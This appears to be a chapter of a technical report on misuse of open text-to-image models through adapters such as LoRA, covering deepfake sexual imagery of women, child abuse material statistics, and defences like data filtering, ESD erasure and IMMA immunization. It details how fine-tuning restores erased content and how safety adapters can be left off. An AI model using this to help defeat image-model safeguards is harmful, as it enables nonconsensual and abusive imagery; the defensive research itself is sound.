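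There is much less evidence about the other three kinds of adapter. Civitai has a separate request category for embeddings, the usual name for Textual Inversion files, but LoRAs, images and full models account for about 95 percent of requests, leaving about 5 percent for embeddings and all other categories. A DreamBooth subject could fall under LoRAs or full models, depending on how its maker saved it. ControlNet has no category of its own, and the forum study's list of resources includes neither ControlNet nor Textual Inversion. The closer study by Hawkins and colleagues took only LoRAs from Civitai, and the survey of 63,288 adapters by Africa and colleagues covers only LoRAs, so neither can be used to compare the four kinds.

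LoRA is still the format to defend against first, but its lead may come partly from counting files rather than uses. Depicting each new person requires a new LoRA, while one ControlNet or image-prompt adapter works for everybody. If a thousand people misused the same general-purpose file, it would appear in these counts once or not at all.

Anyone with a copy of a LoRA can also keep generating new images, whereas a commissioned picture is only one image. Ghosh and colleagues see this as a reason to worry about the file itself, since it can circulate long after the original request has closed.

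### Makers and users

A fairly small group uploads most of the files. Hawkins and colleagues traced the 34,439 "Celebrity" models to 2,804 accounts, an average of 12 each. Almost half the accounts, 1,397, had uploaded just one model, while one had uploaded 975. Repeat uploaders supplied 96 percent of the files, so a host that acted against them would reach nearly all of the models. However, an account isn't necessarily one person, and the uploader may not have trained the model.

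Demand is less concentrated than supply, so banning a few requesters would probably achieve less than banning a few suppliers. In the bounty study, the most active fifth of requesters posted 56 percent of the deepfake requests, only slightly more than the 53 percent for requests the study classed as safe for work.

Money doesn't seem to explain the volume of uploads. Tips for all the "Celebrity" models came to about $1,500, or roughly four cents per model. Bounties are a separate source of income, and 84 percent of all bounties ended with an award.

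The "Celebrity" models were downloaded 14.9 million times in total, an average of about 430 downloads each. The hundred most popular accounted for just under 10 percent of those downloads, so a host that reviewed only its most popular files would miss most of the downloads.

The forum study gives some idea of how people learn to make adapters. Medeiros and colleagues labelled comments by purpose, such as sharing images, asking for them or teaching others. Teaching made up only 1.3 percent of comments on the anonymous forum. Of the 172 people with usernames who shared generated images, 71 had first appeared in another role, usually as ordinary participants. Forty of those 71 had exchanged messages with a teacher before they shared their first image. The researchers conclude that disrupting the teaching may deter more people than removing images. That is plausible, but they don't report how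 many people talked to a teacher and never shared anything. People with usernames also wrote only about 4 percent of the comments and may not be typical.

The researchers counted 17,702 posts asking others on the forum to make images, of which only 62 got an image or file in a public reply. The true number of successful requests is probably higher, because the automatic labelling tended to miss cases and the study couldn't see private replies. Even so, someone without the skills to make the images would have good reason to look for a ready-made adapter or a commercial app instead.

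Discussion on the site covered many topics, but the researchers tracked only mentions of commercial apps that turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. They found 54 such apps, mentioned in 3,683 posts and comments, or about 5 percent of those collected. Two-thirds of these mentions included referral links, which typically earn the sender free credits. Customers don't need to know what an adapter is, and the technology behind each app runs on the operator's machines. Safeguards on an open model would therefore affect them only if the operator had built the app on that model.

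### Targets

Nearly all the people depicted are women. In their closer study, Hawkins and colleagues set aside little-used files and sorted the rest by hand. Just over 2,000 files depicted identifiable people, 96 percent of whom were women, judging by their names. About 90 percent of the deepfake requests in the bounty study were for images of women. On the anonymous forum, Medeiros and colleagues followed links in the instruction guides and found 156 LoRAs aimed at 141 female celebrities and none aimed at men. Because three different methods produced much the same result, this is the firmest finding in the evidence.

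Most of the known targets are also famous, partly because researchers looked at models tagged "Celebrity". Even so, more than 1,000 of those models also had an Instagram tag, and one depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 followers. In 2023, 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported at least one paid request aimed at a private person with no significant public presence online. The forum study flagged 1,259 comments about targeting private individuals, and one commenter claimed to have made LoRAs of people he knew. Someone who trains a LoRA on a classmate doesn't need to upload it, so a host may never have the chance to stop it.

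The number of these adapters made for sexual images is harder to establish. Ghosh and colleagues classed only 24 of 323 deepfake requests as sexual or otherwise explicit. In the "Celebrity" collection, 14.5 percent of models had the tag "sexy", and well under 1 percent had "nude" or "nsfw". But Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave users a reason to hide what they wanted. The bounty study may also have missed some cases because the language model refused to process the most explicit images, so the researchers gave it only the titles and descriptions of requests with explicit sample images.

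Civitai's own warnings had a similar gap. The site can attach a notice limiting a request for a real person's likeness to work-safe images. The notice appeared on 86 percent of the deepfake requests classed as safe for work, but only 58 percent of the explicit ones.

The purpose of the LoRAs in Transformer's investigation was more obvious, because their file names paired them with a model that people use mainly to generate pornography. The LoRA supplies only the likeness, so a developer can block this simple combination by keeping sexual content out of a new model. People can still switch to a different model or train a second adapter to restore the sexual content.

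#### Child sexual abuse material

Severity matters more than frequency when deciding how much effort to put into preventing child sexual abuse material. The most recent large figure comes from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American organization that runs the CyberTipline for reporting such material. According to Medeiros and colleagues, it received more than 30,000 reports in 2025 of people trying to generate this material with uploaded images or text prompts. The figure doesn't show how many images were generated or how many people used an adapter, and it would seldom include people who generate images offline.

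On hosting sites, Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed for photorealistic images of minors. They also cite a progress report in which Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimized for child abuse material and was removing about five to ten models a month. That enforcement probably helps explain why they found none, and people who make such models have strong reasons to stay off public sites.

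The forum study's researchers flagged 4,153 comments that referred to minors and reported the thread to the CyberTipline. Most of the comments were about adult public figures in underage scenarios or people close to the age of majority, so a protection limited to photographs of actual children would miss much of what the commenters discussed.

### What the evidence cannot measure

The studies can't show how many adapters people share privately. Some long-standing members of the anonymous forum said they used encrypted groups for their more extreme material because they thought they were less likely to face legal action there.

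Pressure on public sites may push more sharing into private channels. Medeiros and colleagues saw a brief rise in mentions of adapters and other tools in July and August 2025, after Civitai removed models of real people in May, and they suggest that people had moved to the forum. They may be right, but their data begins on June 9, so it includes no period before the removal for comparison, and June is incomplete.

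Download counts don't measure how much people used the files, since one person may never open an adapter they downloaded while another generates thousands of pictures with it. Hawkins and colleagues chose not to generate any images, for ethical reasons, so they couldn't check how realistic or sexual the adapters' output was. The two sites' download figures also aren't directly comparable, because Civitai reports lifetime downloads and Hugging Face reports monthly ones.

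Nobody knows what share of the harm depends on adapters. Two general-purpose models accounted for about a quarter of the anonymous forum's mentions of models, and some people may need only one of those, without an adapter. The forum study also cites incidents at nearly 90 schools in 28 countries since 2023, in which students used "nudify" tools to make sexual images of classmates. Such a tool might run an adapter, an unmodified base model or ordinary editing software. Removing every harmful LoRA would stop some of this abuse, but some would continue by other means.

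### A protection goal for a hypothetical developer

The evidence points to sexual images of real adults, mostly women, as the best-documented misuse, and to LoRA as the most likely adapter. A company about to release an open image model should plan for people to run it on private computers, where it can't rely on filters or a licence.

The company can try to stop adapters from restoring sexual content, which would protect even people whose likenesses the company has never seen. It should not try to block every adapter that learns a face, because people have good reasons to make a LoRA of themselves or, with permission, of a friend.

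The goal also needs a failure rate, and a rate per image can be misleading. Let $p$ be the chance that one image shows the blocked content. If the images are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ images shows it is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a defence blocks 99 percent of unsafe images, someone who tries to generate a hundred still has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one ($1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$), assuming the attempts are independent. A working LoRA can also spread to hundreds of other users, so it makes more sense to count the adapters that succeed than the images that are blocked.

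A limit of one successful adapter in a hundred is a judgement, but the company can test it. If the true rate were 1 percent, the chance of seeing no successes among 300 independently trained test adapters would be about 5 percent. Child abuse material needs a separate, stricter goal, under which a single success with a benign proxy would be enough to delay release.

For sexual images of adults, the company might write:

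> A person using our model on a home computer should not be able to restore photorealistic sexual content with a LoRA, either by using it alone or by combining it with a LoRA of a real person. We assume this person has removed our filters and ignores our licence. We will test with benign proxies and count an adapter as successful if any of 100 images clearly shows the blocked content. More than one successful adapter in 100 is unacceptable, and we will not describe the model as protected unless our tests rule that out. LoRAs for ordinary subjects and styles must continue to work.

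## Removing content before release, and how quickly it returns

The company in the last section wants a model that won't produce photorealistic sexual images, even with a LoRA attached. It can filter such images out of the training data, erase the concept from the finished weights, or do both. Filtering has to happen before an expensive training run. Erasure takes a short extra run at the end, so a developer can also use it on problems discovered after training. Both methods make the released model less likely to produce these images from a prompt, but neither has held up well against further training.

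### Filtering the training data

Stable Diffusion 2.0 is the best-known filtered model. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) report in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* that training it took 150,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). They tested it on 4,703 prompts from I2P, a benchmark of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 417 of the filtered model's images, compared with 796 for the older Stable Diffusion 1.4. Filtering probably explains much of this drop, but version 2.0 also has a different text encoder, so the comparison can't isolate the filter's effect.

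The most thorough test of filtering concerns child sexual abuse material. Removing known illegal images isn't enough, because a model can combine things it learned separately. A filter has to remove either images of children or sexual content. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) chose to remove images of children, since "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct".

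They first compared more than 20 automatic ways of finding children in captioned images. The best one combined a model that answers questions about images with a long list of words to look for in captions. It found 93.9 percent of the images of children in a hand-labelled sample, but wrongly flagged 35 percent of the images that showed only adults. About 7 percent of the images in the full dataset show a child. At that rate, the detector would miss about 4 million images of children in a dataset of a billion.

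The team then trained pairs of models from scratch, using the Stable Diffusion 1 design. In each pair, one model was trained on a full dataset and the other on a filtered copy, with everything else the same. The two datasets had 2.3 million and 34.3 million images, all chosen because they contained faces. Filtering left roughly 10,000 images of children in the smaller dataset and 519,000 in the larger.

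The benign proxy was a child wearing glasses. Glasses stand in for the sexual content because the model has to combine them with a child as a separate concept, and because they can change how recognizable the child is. Human raters judged whether each generated image showed a child wearing glasses.

Filtering made the proxy harder to produce, but not by enough. Someone typing prompts into the filtered models needed 12 attempts on the smaller dataset and 9 on the larger for a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. By the formula in the last section, between a fifth and a third of single attempts succeeded. A program that automatically rewrote prompts reduced the number of attempts to 9 and 7. Filtering also made the children in the images look older, by seven to eight years according to raters.

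Fine-tuning removed most of this protection. The researchers trained a LoRA for each filtered model on ordinary pictures of children, without selecting for glasses. Afterwards, the smaller model needed one more attempt than its unfiltered version, and the larger model needed no more. The age gap shrank to about three years. The team found no significant difference between filtered and unfiltered models when using DreamBooth models of three individual children, although only five raters judged those images.

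A better detector wouldn't have solved the problem. Creţu and colleagues simulated a perfect filter by testing Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon character that appeared after the model was trained. No prompt they tried produced the character, even when they described it in detail. After LoRA training on pictures of it, 87 of 100 images showed Sprigatito wearing glasses. The name contains "gatito", Spanish for "kitten", which might have helped the model, so they repeated the test with the letters scrambled. They had to train more of the model this time, but 85 of 100 images were still successful.

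Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering images of children out of training data gives open models no protection. That is a sensible planning assumption, but it goes a little further than their proxy test with glasses can establish. They acknowledge that abuse imagery is more complex than the proxy, and their models were small by commercial standards. They expect larger models to be easier to misuse, because the same detector misses more images in a larger dataset and larger models combine concepts better.

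The filter had side effects too. The filtered model trained on the face dataset was worse at drawing playgrounds, presumably because most of its playground pictures had contained children. Both filtered models drew older women when asked for a "mother". A standard measure of overall image quality barely changed, so a developer who relies on it could miss such damage. A filter with fewer false alarms fixed some of these problems and caused others.

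### How ESD erases a concept

Gandikota and colleagues designed Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) to avoid the cost of retraining. It needs a short description of the unwanted concept but no pictures, because it uses what the model learned in training.

Suppose a developer wants to erase parachutes. ESD starts with two copies of the model. One stays frozen, with weights $\theta^*$, and training changes the other, with weights $\theta$. The second copy partly draws a parachute and stops while the picture is still noisy. The frozen copy then estimates the noise in that unfinished picture twice, once with the prompt "parachute" and once with no prompt. The difference between the two estimates is the effect of the word. ESD subtracts that effect from the estimate made without a prompt, and trains the second copy to give the result whenever it sees the word:

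$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)-\eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)\right]$$

Here $c$ is the encoded word, the terms without $c$ are the estimates made with no prompt, and $\eta$ sets how strongly the target is pushed away from the word. If the frozen copy estimates 0.5 at some position without a prompt and 0.8 with "parachute", the word contributes 0.3. With $\eta=1$, the target is $0.5-0.3=0.2$. Learning to match such targets over many unfinished pictures and noise levels steers the trained copy away from parachutes.

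ESD's target lies beyond the neutral prediction, on the side away from the forbidden concept. People often describe erasure as teaching the model to treat a forbidden prompt like a neutral one, which would correspond to $\eta=0$ and a target of 0.5. *All but One* (2023) describes a later method, Safe self-Distillation Diffusion (SDD), that does aim for the neutral result, and others that redirect the concept to a broader one, so that a named breed might become "dog".

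The same idea can be written in terms of probabilities. ESD aims for a model in which the chance of an image $x$ is

$$P_\theta(x)\;\propto\;\frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The denominator is the original model's probability that the image shows the concept. If two images start out equally likely, but one has a 0.9 probability of showing a parachute and the other 0.1, then setting $\eta=1$ makes the first one-ninth as likely as the second.

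The developer also chooses which layers to train. The version called ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image. Gandikota and colleagues recommend it for artistic styles because it removes a painter's style when the prompt names the painter and mostly leaves other styles alone. ESD-u changes the other layers, and it removed traces of Van Gogh from many other artists' styles. This broader effect is a drawback when removing a style but useful when removing nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

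Stronger erasure usually involves a trade-off. *Obliviate* (2026) applied the same kind of negative guidance to autoregressive image models, which build a picture piece by piece. Raising $\eta$ generally removed more of the concept, but in one model, EMU3-Gen, high values badly reduced image quality. *CRCE* (2025) points out another weakness: ESD works on the named concept without considering related ones. Erasing "parachute" does not specifically address "skydiver", so the developer has to check whether prompts for a skydiver still produce parachutes.

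### Why the concept may still be there

In 2023, Gandikota and colleagues claimed that nobody could circumvent ESD, even with access to the weights. They were right in the sense that users can't switch it off as they can a filter, but later work has contradicted the broader claim.

The training target explains why. ESD only requires the model to give a different noise estimate when the prompt contains the chosen words. Training may meet that requirement most easily by changing how the network responds to those words, without changing the parts it uses to draw curved fabric and cords. ESD-x partly builds this in, because it leaves every layer outside cross-attention unchanged. ESD-u does alter the drawing layers, but its loss still measures only the model's output for the chosen prompt, not whether the model has lost the ability to draw the content.

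This fits the finding, described earlier, that learned word vectors could bring back supposedly erased concepts without any change to the weights. It also suggests a weakness in the usual test of erasure, which is to prompt the model with the concept's name and count the images that show the concept. A model can pass that test by losing only the link between the name and the concept, which would do little to slow down someone using a LoRA.

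### How fast erased objects return

Researchers measure relearning by erasing a concept, fine-tuning the model on pictures of it, and counting how often the concept appears. Zheng and Yeh did this with ten kinds of object in their 2023 paper on IMMA, a method of immunizing models. They used ESD to erase each object from a separate copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4, then trained a LoRA on pictures of the object made by the original model. They ran an image classifier on 500 new pictures per object. On average, it recognized the erased object in 1.3 percent of pictures before the LoRA training and 45.5 percent after three passes through the training pictures.

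| Erased object | Recognized after erasure (%) | Recognized after three epochs of LoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Chain saw | 0.0 | 15.2 |
| English springer (a dog) | 0.4 | 15.6 |
| Golf ball | 0.4 | 22.4 |
| Garbage truck | 3.0 | 40.8 |
| Tench (a fish) | 1.0 | 50.8 |
| Gas pump | 0.0 | 63.4 |
| Church | 5.6 | 73.4 |
| French horn | 0.2 | 80.2 |
| Parachute | 2.0 | 91.0 |

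Results varied widely around the average. ESD almost completely withstood LoRA for cassette players but gave little or no protection for parachutes. The score straight after erasure was a poor predictor of how well an object would stay erased. French horns and cassette players both started at 0.2 percent, and chain saws and gas pumps both started at zero, but the objects in each pair returned to different degrees.

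Part of the spread may come from the classifier, which chooses among the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. These include both "tape player" and "cassette player", so a LoRA might bring back a good cassette player that the classifier mislabels, while a parachute is hard to confuse with anything else. Zheng and Yeh compare each result with the erased model. A score for the original model would help to show whether the classifier is responsible, because an object it rarely recognized before erasure can't show much of a recovery. ESD may also have damaged the ability to draw some objects more than others. For planning, the parachute result matters more than the average, since a person misusing a model cares about a single concept.

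Nudity came back less completely in the same paper. After LoRA training on a model with nudity erased, a detector still counted 60 percent fewer instances of nudity in its images than in the original model's. This measure differs from the object scores, so the two can't be compared directly. The partial return could mean that a broad concept takes longer to restore than a single object, or just that the training stopped early.

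Abdalla and colleagues tracked the return of a painting style more closely in their 2025 paper on GIFT, another immunization method. They erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ESD, then fine-tuned the model on paintings in that style. By about step 100, where a step is one update of the weights, the model was using the style again and could apply it to a cat, which was not in the training pictures. With more training, the model began to copy the training images and follow prompts less well. Abdalla and colleagues conclude that restoring an erased style takes essentially the same effort as fine-tuning a model with nothing erased.

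### When harmless training brings content back

Quick relearning doesn't prove that an erased concept was still in the weights, since a LoRA can also teach a model something new, as it did with Sprigatito. Training on unrelated pictures is a better test. If the erased concept returns when none of the training pictures contain it, the knowledge must have survived in the weights.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safety Alignment Backfires* by fine-tuning safety-edited models on a harmless collection of Pokémon pictures. In one setup, they erased nudity from Stable Diffusion with ESD, storing the edit as a LoRA, and then trained a second LoRA on the Pokémon. The share of unsafe images rose from 3.9 percent, the lowest of the three setups before fine-tuning, to 20.0 percent, the highest afterwards. When they made both changes to the full weights, it rose from 9.2 to 13.6 percent.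 When they erased nudity in the full weights and used a LoRA for the Pokémon, it stayed about level, at 8.9 percent, though nudity alone still rose slightly.

Unsafe images increased early in training, before the model had picked up the cartoon style. Kim and colleagues suggest that the weights first drift back towards their state before the safety edit and only then adapt to the new material. They checked what each LoRA had learned by subtracting it from the original model. Subtracting the safety LoRA made the model produce explicit images from mild prompts, as expected. The Pokémon LoRA had partly learned to cancel the safety edit, since subtracting it made the model produce less nudity, even when prompted for it.

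Kim and colleagues propose keeping the safety edit in a separate LoRA, detaching it while the model learns the new material, and reattaching it afterwards. The new LoRA then has no safety edit to cancel. They report that this prevents relearning without harming the new task. The method could suit a company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own machines, but on a private computer the user could leave the safety LoRA off.

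Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, call the same effect concept resurgence. They applied seven erasure methods to two versions of Stable Diffusion, then fine-tuned the models on other concepts of the same kind. For example, after erasing 100 celebrities, they fine-tuned on different celebrities. The table shows the percentage of test images in which a detector found the erased content, for four of the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

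| Method | Celebrities, before and after | Objects, before and after | Unsafe content, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 → 69.3 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

The researchers call the new training pictures unrelated, but that is too strong, because training on other famous faces could easily strengthen whatever the model uses to turn a name into a face. It still couldn't teach the model what a removed celebrity looks like, so the result supports the view that the model had kept that knowledge.

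Unified concept editing (UCE) was the most stable method. It calculates new cross-attention weights by formula so that an erased name leads to something more general, such as "a person". Suriyakumar and colleagues think this direct edit makes it stable, since the methods that erase by gradual training fared worse. MACE, which combines a formula with training, came in between. But UCE's figures for unsafe content are stable mainly because it removed so little. Almost two-thirds of the images were unsafe before any fine-tuning. Violence and self-harm are harder to redirect than a name because they can appear under thousands of different wordings. All these tests also used harmless training pictures, so they didn't measure how UCE would hold up if someone trained on the erased subject itself.

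After harmless fine-tuning, a model prompted for an airplane sometimes drew a car, which was one of the erased objects. The problem grew with the number of erased concepts when ESD was used, but not with the other six methods.

#### A simple model of resurgence

Suriyakumar and colleagues offer a partial explanation, worked out for a much simpler diffusion model with a single weight matrix. Harmless training moves the weights in certain directions. The concept stays erased if those directions are at right angles to the ones that erasure cleared. Otherwise, some of the movement is along the cleared directions, which can bring the concept back.

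In a hypothetical model with two weights, erasure has set the first to zero. Harmless training then moves the weights 10 units along the direction $(0.1,\,0.995)$. Nearly all of that movement is in the second weight, but the first still rises from 0 to 1. In a model with hundreds of millions of weights, the directions of erasure and harmless training are unlikely to be exactly at right angles.

For the single-matrix model, the researchers derive a minimum size for the spillover at noise level $t$:

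$$\lVert P_{\mathcal C}(\nabla L_t)\rVert\;\ge\;2\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}$$

The gradient $\nabla L_t$ gives the change training makes to the weights, and $P_{\mathcal C}$ keeps only the part that lies in the erased directions. The number $\gamma$ measures the overlap between those directions and the ones used in training. A second bound shows that a small spillover can still change the weights a lot where the loss is nearly flat, because changing the weights there barely raises the loss.

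The bound is more useful for explaining resurgence than for predicting it. Its $\gamma$ is the smallest overlap among the training directions. If even one direction has zero overlap, the bound guarantees nothing, even when others overlap strongly. The researchers also acknowledge that real image models have many layers and aren't linear.

### Newer models

Most of these results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which date from 2022. Kim and colleagues also tested FLUX.1 [dev], a 2024 model from Black Forest Labs with a newer design. They trained a LoRA on the Pokémon pictures and used prompts that asked for a signature. Signatures appeared in 3 percent of pictures before training and 25 percent after, although the training pictures contained none. They also show examples of the fine-tuned model drawing more undressed figures, but they give no rate.

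That is a limited warning about the newer design. Black Forest Labs hadn't published how it made FLUX.1 safe, so Kim and colleagues had to presume that it had suppressed signatures and nudity on purpose. Signatures are also a mild test. The later FLUX.2 models had the targeted safety training described earlier, and a result from FLUX.1 can't show whether that training still works after a LoRA is applied.

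Erasure methods have had to change for flow-matching models such as FLUX. These models predict a velocity, which is the direction and speed at which the noisy picture should move towards a clean one. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) applies the ESD loss to velocities and reduces the picture's attention to the erased word, while a second stage of training protects unrelated concepts. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) trains the model to maximize a reward for erasure. For open models, the most important results for these methods are also those measured after fine-tuning.

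The same applies to protective adapters. In a 2025 workshop paper, Kizitskyi and Turuta trained a LoRA for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that moves harmful prompts towards safe ones. It cut the share of hostile prompts that produced harmful images from 31 to 16 percent. With a version trained only on self-harm, the share for that category was 8 percent. If a developer ships such a LoRA as a separate file, users can leave it out as easily as the safety checker. Merging it into the weights would prevent that, but the merged edit could then be cancelled in the way Kim and colleagues observed.

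### Why developers should still filter and erase

Most people who use an image model never fine-tune it. Filtering and erasure both help these users because the released model produces unsafe images they didn't ask for less often. Suriyakumar and colleagues show how easily erasure fails but still call it a valuable tool.

Removal also makes misuse harder, though not by much. Creţu and colleagues propose that a defence for an open model should make adaptation about as much work as training from scratch. Stable Diffusion 2.0 took 150,000 GPU-hours to train, and their own adaptations each took less than one GPU-hour. But even a little extra work stops some people. Anyone can get unsafe images from an unfiltered model by typing a prompt, while a filtered or erased model requires training skills or somebody else's adapter, which a hosting site can find and refuse.

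Removal should also stop the simple combination described earlier, in which the LoRA supplies only a person's likeness. This protection may be weaker than it looks, because if training on Pokémon images can restore a model's ability to generate nudity, training on one person's holiday photographs might unintentionally do the same. The company could check by training ordinary LoRAs of consenting adults and measuring how often they produce sexual images.

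A company training its own model should filter the training data first, because adding a filter later means retraining from scratch. Filtering out sexual content, as Black Forest Labs did, serves the goals for both adults and children, since it removes one of the two parts of child abuse imagery. Erasure can then deal with what the filter missed. A company building on somebody else's base model can only use erasure, and should expect it to protect less well than filtering against Textual Inversion, which can recover only what the weights still contain.

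None of the methods tested here would meet the company's limit of one successful LoRA in a hundred. After filtering or erasure, the company could fairly say that the released model seldom draws sexual images when prompted, and give the measured rate. To make any claim about adapters, it would have to fine-tune the model on both harmless pictures and benign proxies, repeat the measurements, and publish the worst result along with the average.

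## Immunizing a model against later fine-tuning

The erasure methods in the last section change what a model draws in response to a prompt, but their loss functions don't measure what the model could learn afterwards. Model immunization adds that measurement. Before release, the developer collects examples of the forbidden concept and uses them to find weights that make the concept hard to learn.

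Zheng and Yeh adapted the idea from meta-learning, a branch of machine learning that often looks for starting weights from which a model can learn new tasks quickly. They instead looked for starting weights from which a model would learn poorly.

A model with only two numbers can illustrate a bad start. Suppose its output is $\theta\phi$, where $\theta$ is a weight in the released file and $\phi$ is the only number in an adapter. The adapter starts at $\phi=0$, much as a LoRA starts with a matrix of zeros. The adapter's maker wants an output of 1, so the loss is $(1-\theta\phi)^2$. One training step of size 0.1 sets $\phi=0.2\,\theta$, so the output becomes $0.2\,\theta^2$.

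If the developer releases the model with $\theta=2$, its output after one step of adapter training is 0.8. With $\theta=0.5$, it is only 0.05. Both models output zero before anyone trains the adapter, so nobody could tell them apart by prompting, yet the second is much harder to fine-tune. It can still be fine-tuned, and after 32 steps its output also passes 0.8.

### IMMA's two nested problems

Zheng and Yeh's method is IMMA, short for "Immunizing text-to-image Models against Malicious Adaptation". It places one optimization problem inside another:

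$$\max_{\theta}\;L(x_{\text{out}},c;\theta,\phi^*)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \phi^*=\arg\min_{\phi}\;L(x_{\text{in}},c;\theta,\phi)$$

Here $c$ is the forbidden concept, $\phi$ is whatever an adaptation method trains, such as a word vector or LoRA's thin matrices, and $L$ is that method's noise-prediction loss. The inner problem, on the right, simulates the attacker by finding the adapter $\phi^*$ that minimizes the loss on some pictures of the concept, $x_{\text{in}}$. The outer problem changes the released weights $\theta$ to maximize the loss with that adapter attached, using a separate draw of pictures, $x_{\text{out}}$.

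To immunize a model against later fine-tuning to generate parachutes, the program attaches a practice LoRA and trains it on parachute pictures. It then measures how well the model and LoRA together predict the noise in other parachute pictures, and adjusts the model's own weights to make that prediction worse. After many rounds of this, the developer discards the practice LoRA and releases the model.

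Training the practice adapter to completion in every round would take too long, so IMMA approximates the inner problem with a single training step per round. It carries the adapter over from one round to the next so that the simulated attacker still gets a reasonable amount of training. Because DreamBooth trains the model's own weights, IMMA also copies those trained values into the model before it takes the outer step. When Zheng and Yeh left out either the carry-over or the copying, DreamBooth learned the forbidden object.

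The outer step changes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt's words influence the picture. This is a reasonable place to interfere with a named concept, but it doesn't prevent someone from training an adapter on other layers. Zheng and Yeh's tests of DreamBooth with LoRA also put the LoRA only on cross-attention layers. Africa and colleagues' survey suggests that most shared LoRAs change other layers too, so the tests don't represent most shared LoRAs.

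#### Why maximizing the loss alone ruins the model

A developer could skip the inner problem and train the model to do badly on parachutes. Zheng and Yeh tried this with a wooden pot as the forbidden object. When they later used DreamBooth to teach the model to generate a purse, the pictures were poor.

The loss has no upper limit, and the model uses many of the same weights to draw pots and purses, so the quickest way to make it mispredict the noise in pot pictures may be to make it mispredict noise in general. IMMA measures the loss after the practice adapter has had a chance to repair the damage, so it gains little from crude damage that a training step can fix. This probably explains why it does less harm. But its formula has no term that protects other content, and its results show some harm to that content.

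### Measuring protection with SGR

Zheng and Yeh compare two adapted models, one with immunization and one without. They score how closely each model's images resemble reference pictures of the forbidden concept. The similarity gap ratio (SGR) is the percentage by which immunization lowers the score:

$$\text{SGR}=\frac{M_{\text{without}}-M_{\text{with}}}{M_{\text{without}}}\times100$$

If the similarity is 0.60 without immunization and 0.48 with it, the SGR is

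$$\frac{0.60-0.48}{0.60}\times100=20\text{ percent}$$

An SGR of zero means no protection, and a negative one means that the immunized model learned the concept better than the original did.

The result depends heavily on the similarity measure, so an SGR figure means little unless the measure is named. Zheng and Yeh used CLIP features, DINO features and LPIPS, which estimates how different two pictures look to people. They subtract LPIPS from one so that a higher score means a closer match. Averaging the values in their tables gives an SGR for erased artistic styles of 5.9 percent by CLIP, 23.8 percent by LPIPS and 24.1 percent by DINO. For erased objects, the figures are 11.4, 23.5 and 41.6 percent, respectively. Some averages in the paper's text differ slightly from those calculated from its tables.

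SGR also doesn't measure the share of forbidden images that a defence blocks. For French horns, the SGR was only 8.1 percent by CLIP and 6.9 percent by LPIPS, but a classifier recognized a horn in 80.2 percent of the adapted model's images without IMMA and 0.4 percent with it. (The classifier results are from after three epochs, or passes through the training pictures, and the SGR may come from later in training.) The CLIP figure is small partly because unrelated pictures can have fairly similar CLIP features, so similarity stays above zero even when the model completely fails to draw a horn. SGR also doesn't measure how many adapters succeed, which is what the company in our example needs to know.

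### What IMMA protected, and what it damaged

Zheng and Yeh first tested IMMA on models from which ESD had erased an object. For each object, they immunized the model with 20 pictures and trained a LoRA on 20 different ones. LoRA training brought average recognition of the erased object back to 45.5 percent without IMMA but only to 2.2 percent with it, close to the 1.3 percent before any LoRA training.

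The damage was considerable. The classifier's accuracy on the nine other kinds of object fell from 70.6 to 49.3 percent.

| Erased object | Recognized after LoRA, without IMMA (%) | Recognized after LoRA, with IMMA (%) | Other objects, before IMMA (%) | Other objects, after IMMA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French horn | 80.2 | 0.4 | 64.9 | 57.6 |
| Parachute | 91.0 | 0.0 | 78.8 | 58.9 |
| Church | 73.4 | 11.8 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
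| Garbage truck | 40.8 | 7.6 | 63.8 | 25.5 |
| Cassette player | 2.0 | 0.2 | 72.0 | 46.4 |
| Average of all ten objects | 45.5 | 2.2 | 70.6 | 49.3 |

Greater damage to other objects didn't mean better protection. Immunizing with IMMA against French horns blocked them almost completely and lowered the other objects' scores by only 7.3 percentage points. Immunizing against garbage trucks lowered those scores by 38.3 points and gave weaker protection. Immunizing against cassette players made little sense because LoRA had barely restored them even without immunization. A developer should therefore measure how well fine-tuning restores a concept before deciding to immunize against it.

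The results for nudity were weaker. After fine-tuning, the model with IMMA produced 20 percent as many detections of nudity as the original Stable Diffusion, compared with 40 percent for the model without IMMA.

IMMA was also tested on whether it could stop a model from learning a particular object, such as one person's car or purse, from four to six photographs. Protection was strongest against Textual Inversion, with an average DINO SGR of 36.6 percent, compared with 27.7 percent against DreamBooth with LoRA and 12.0 percent against ordinary DreamBooth. The CLIP results followed the same order, at 9.1, 6.6 and 2.3 percent. DreamBooth may have been harder to stop because it can retrain the weights that IMMA altered, while Textual Inversion can change only a word vector.

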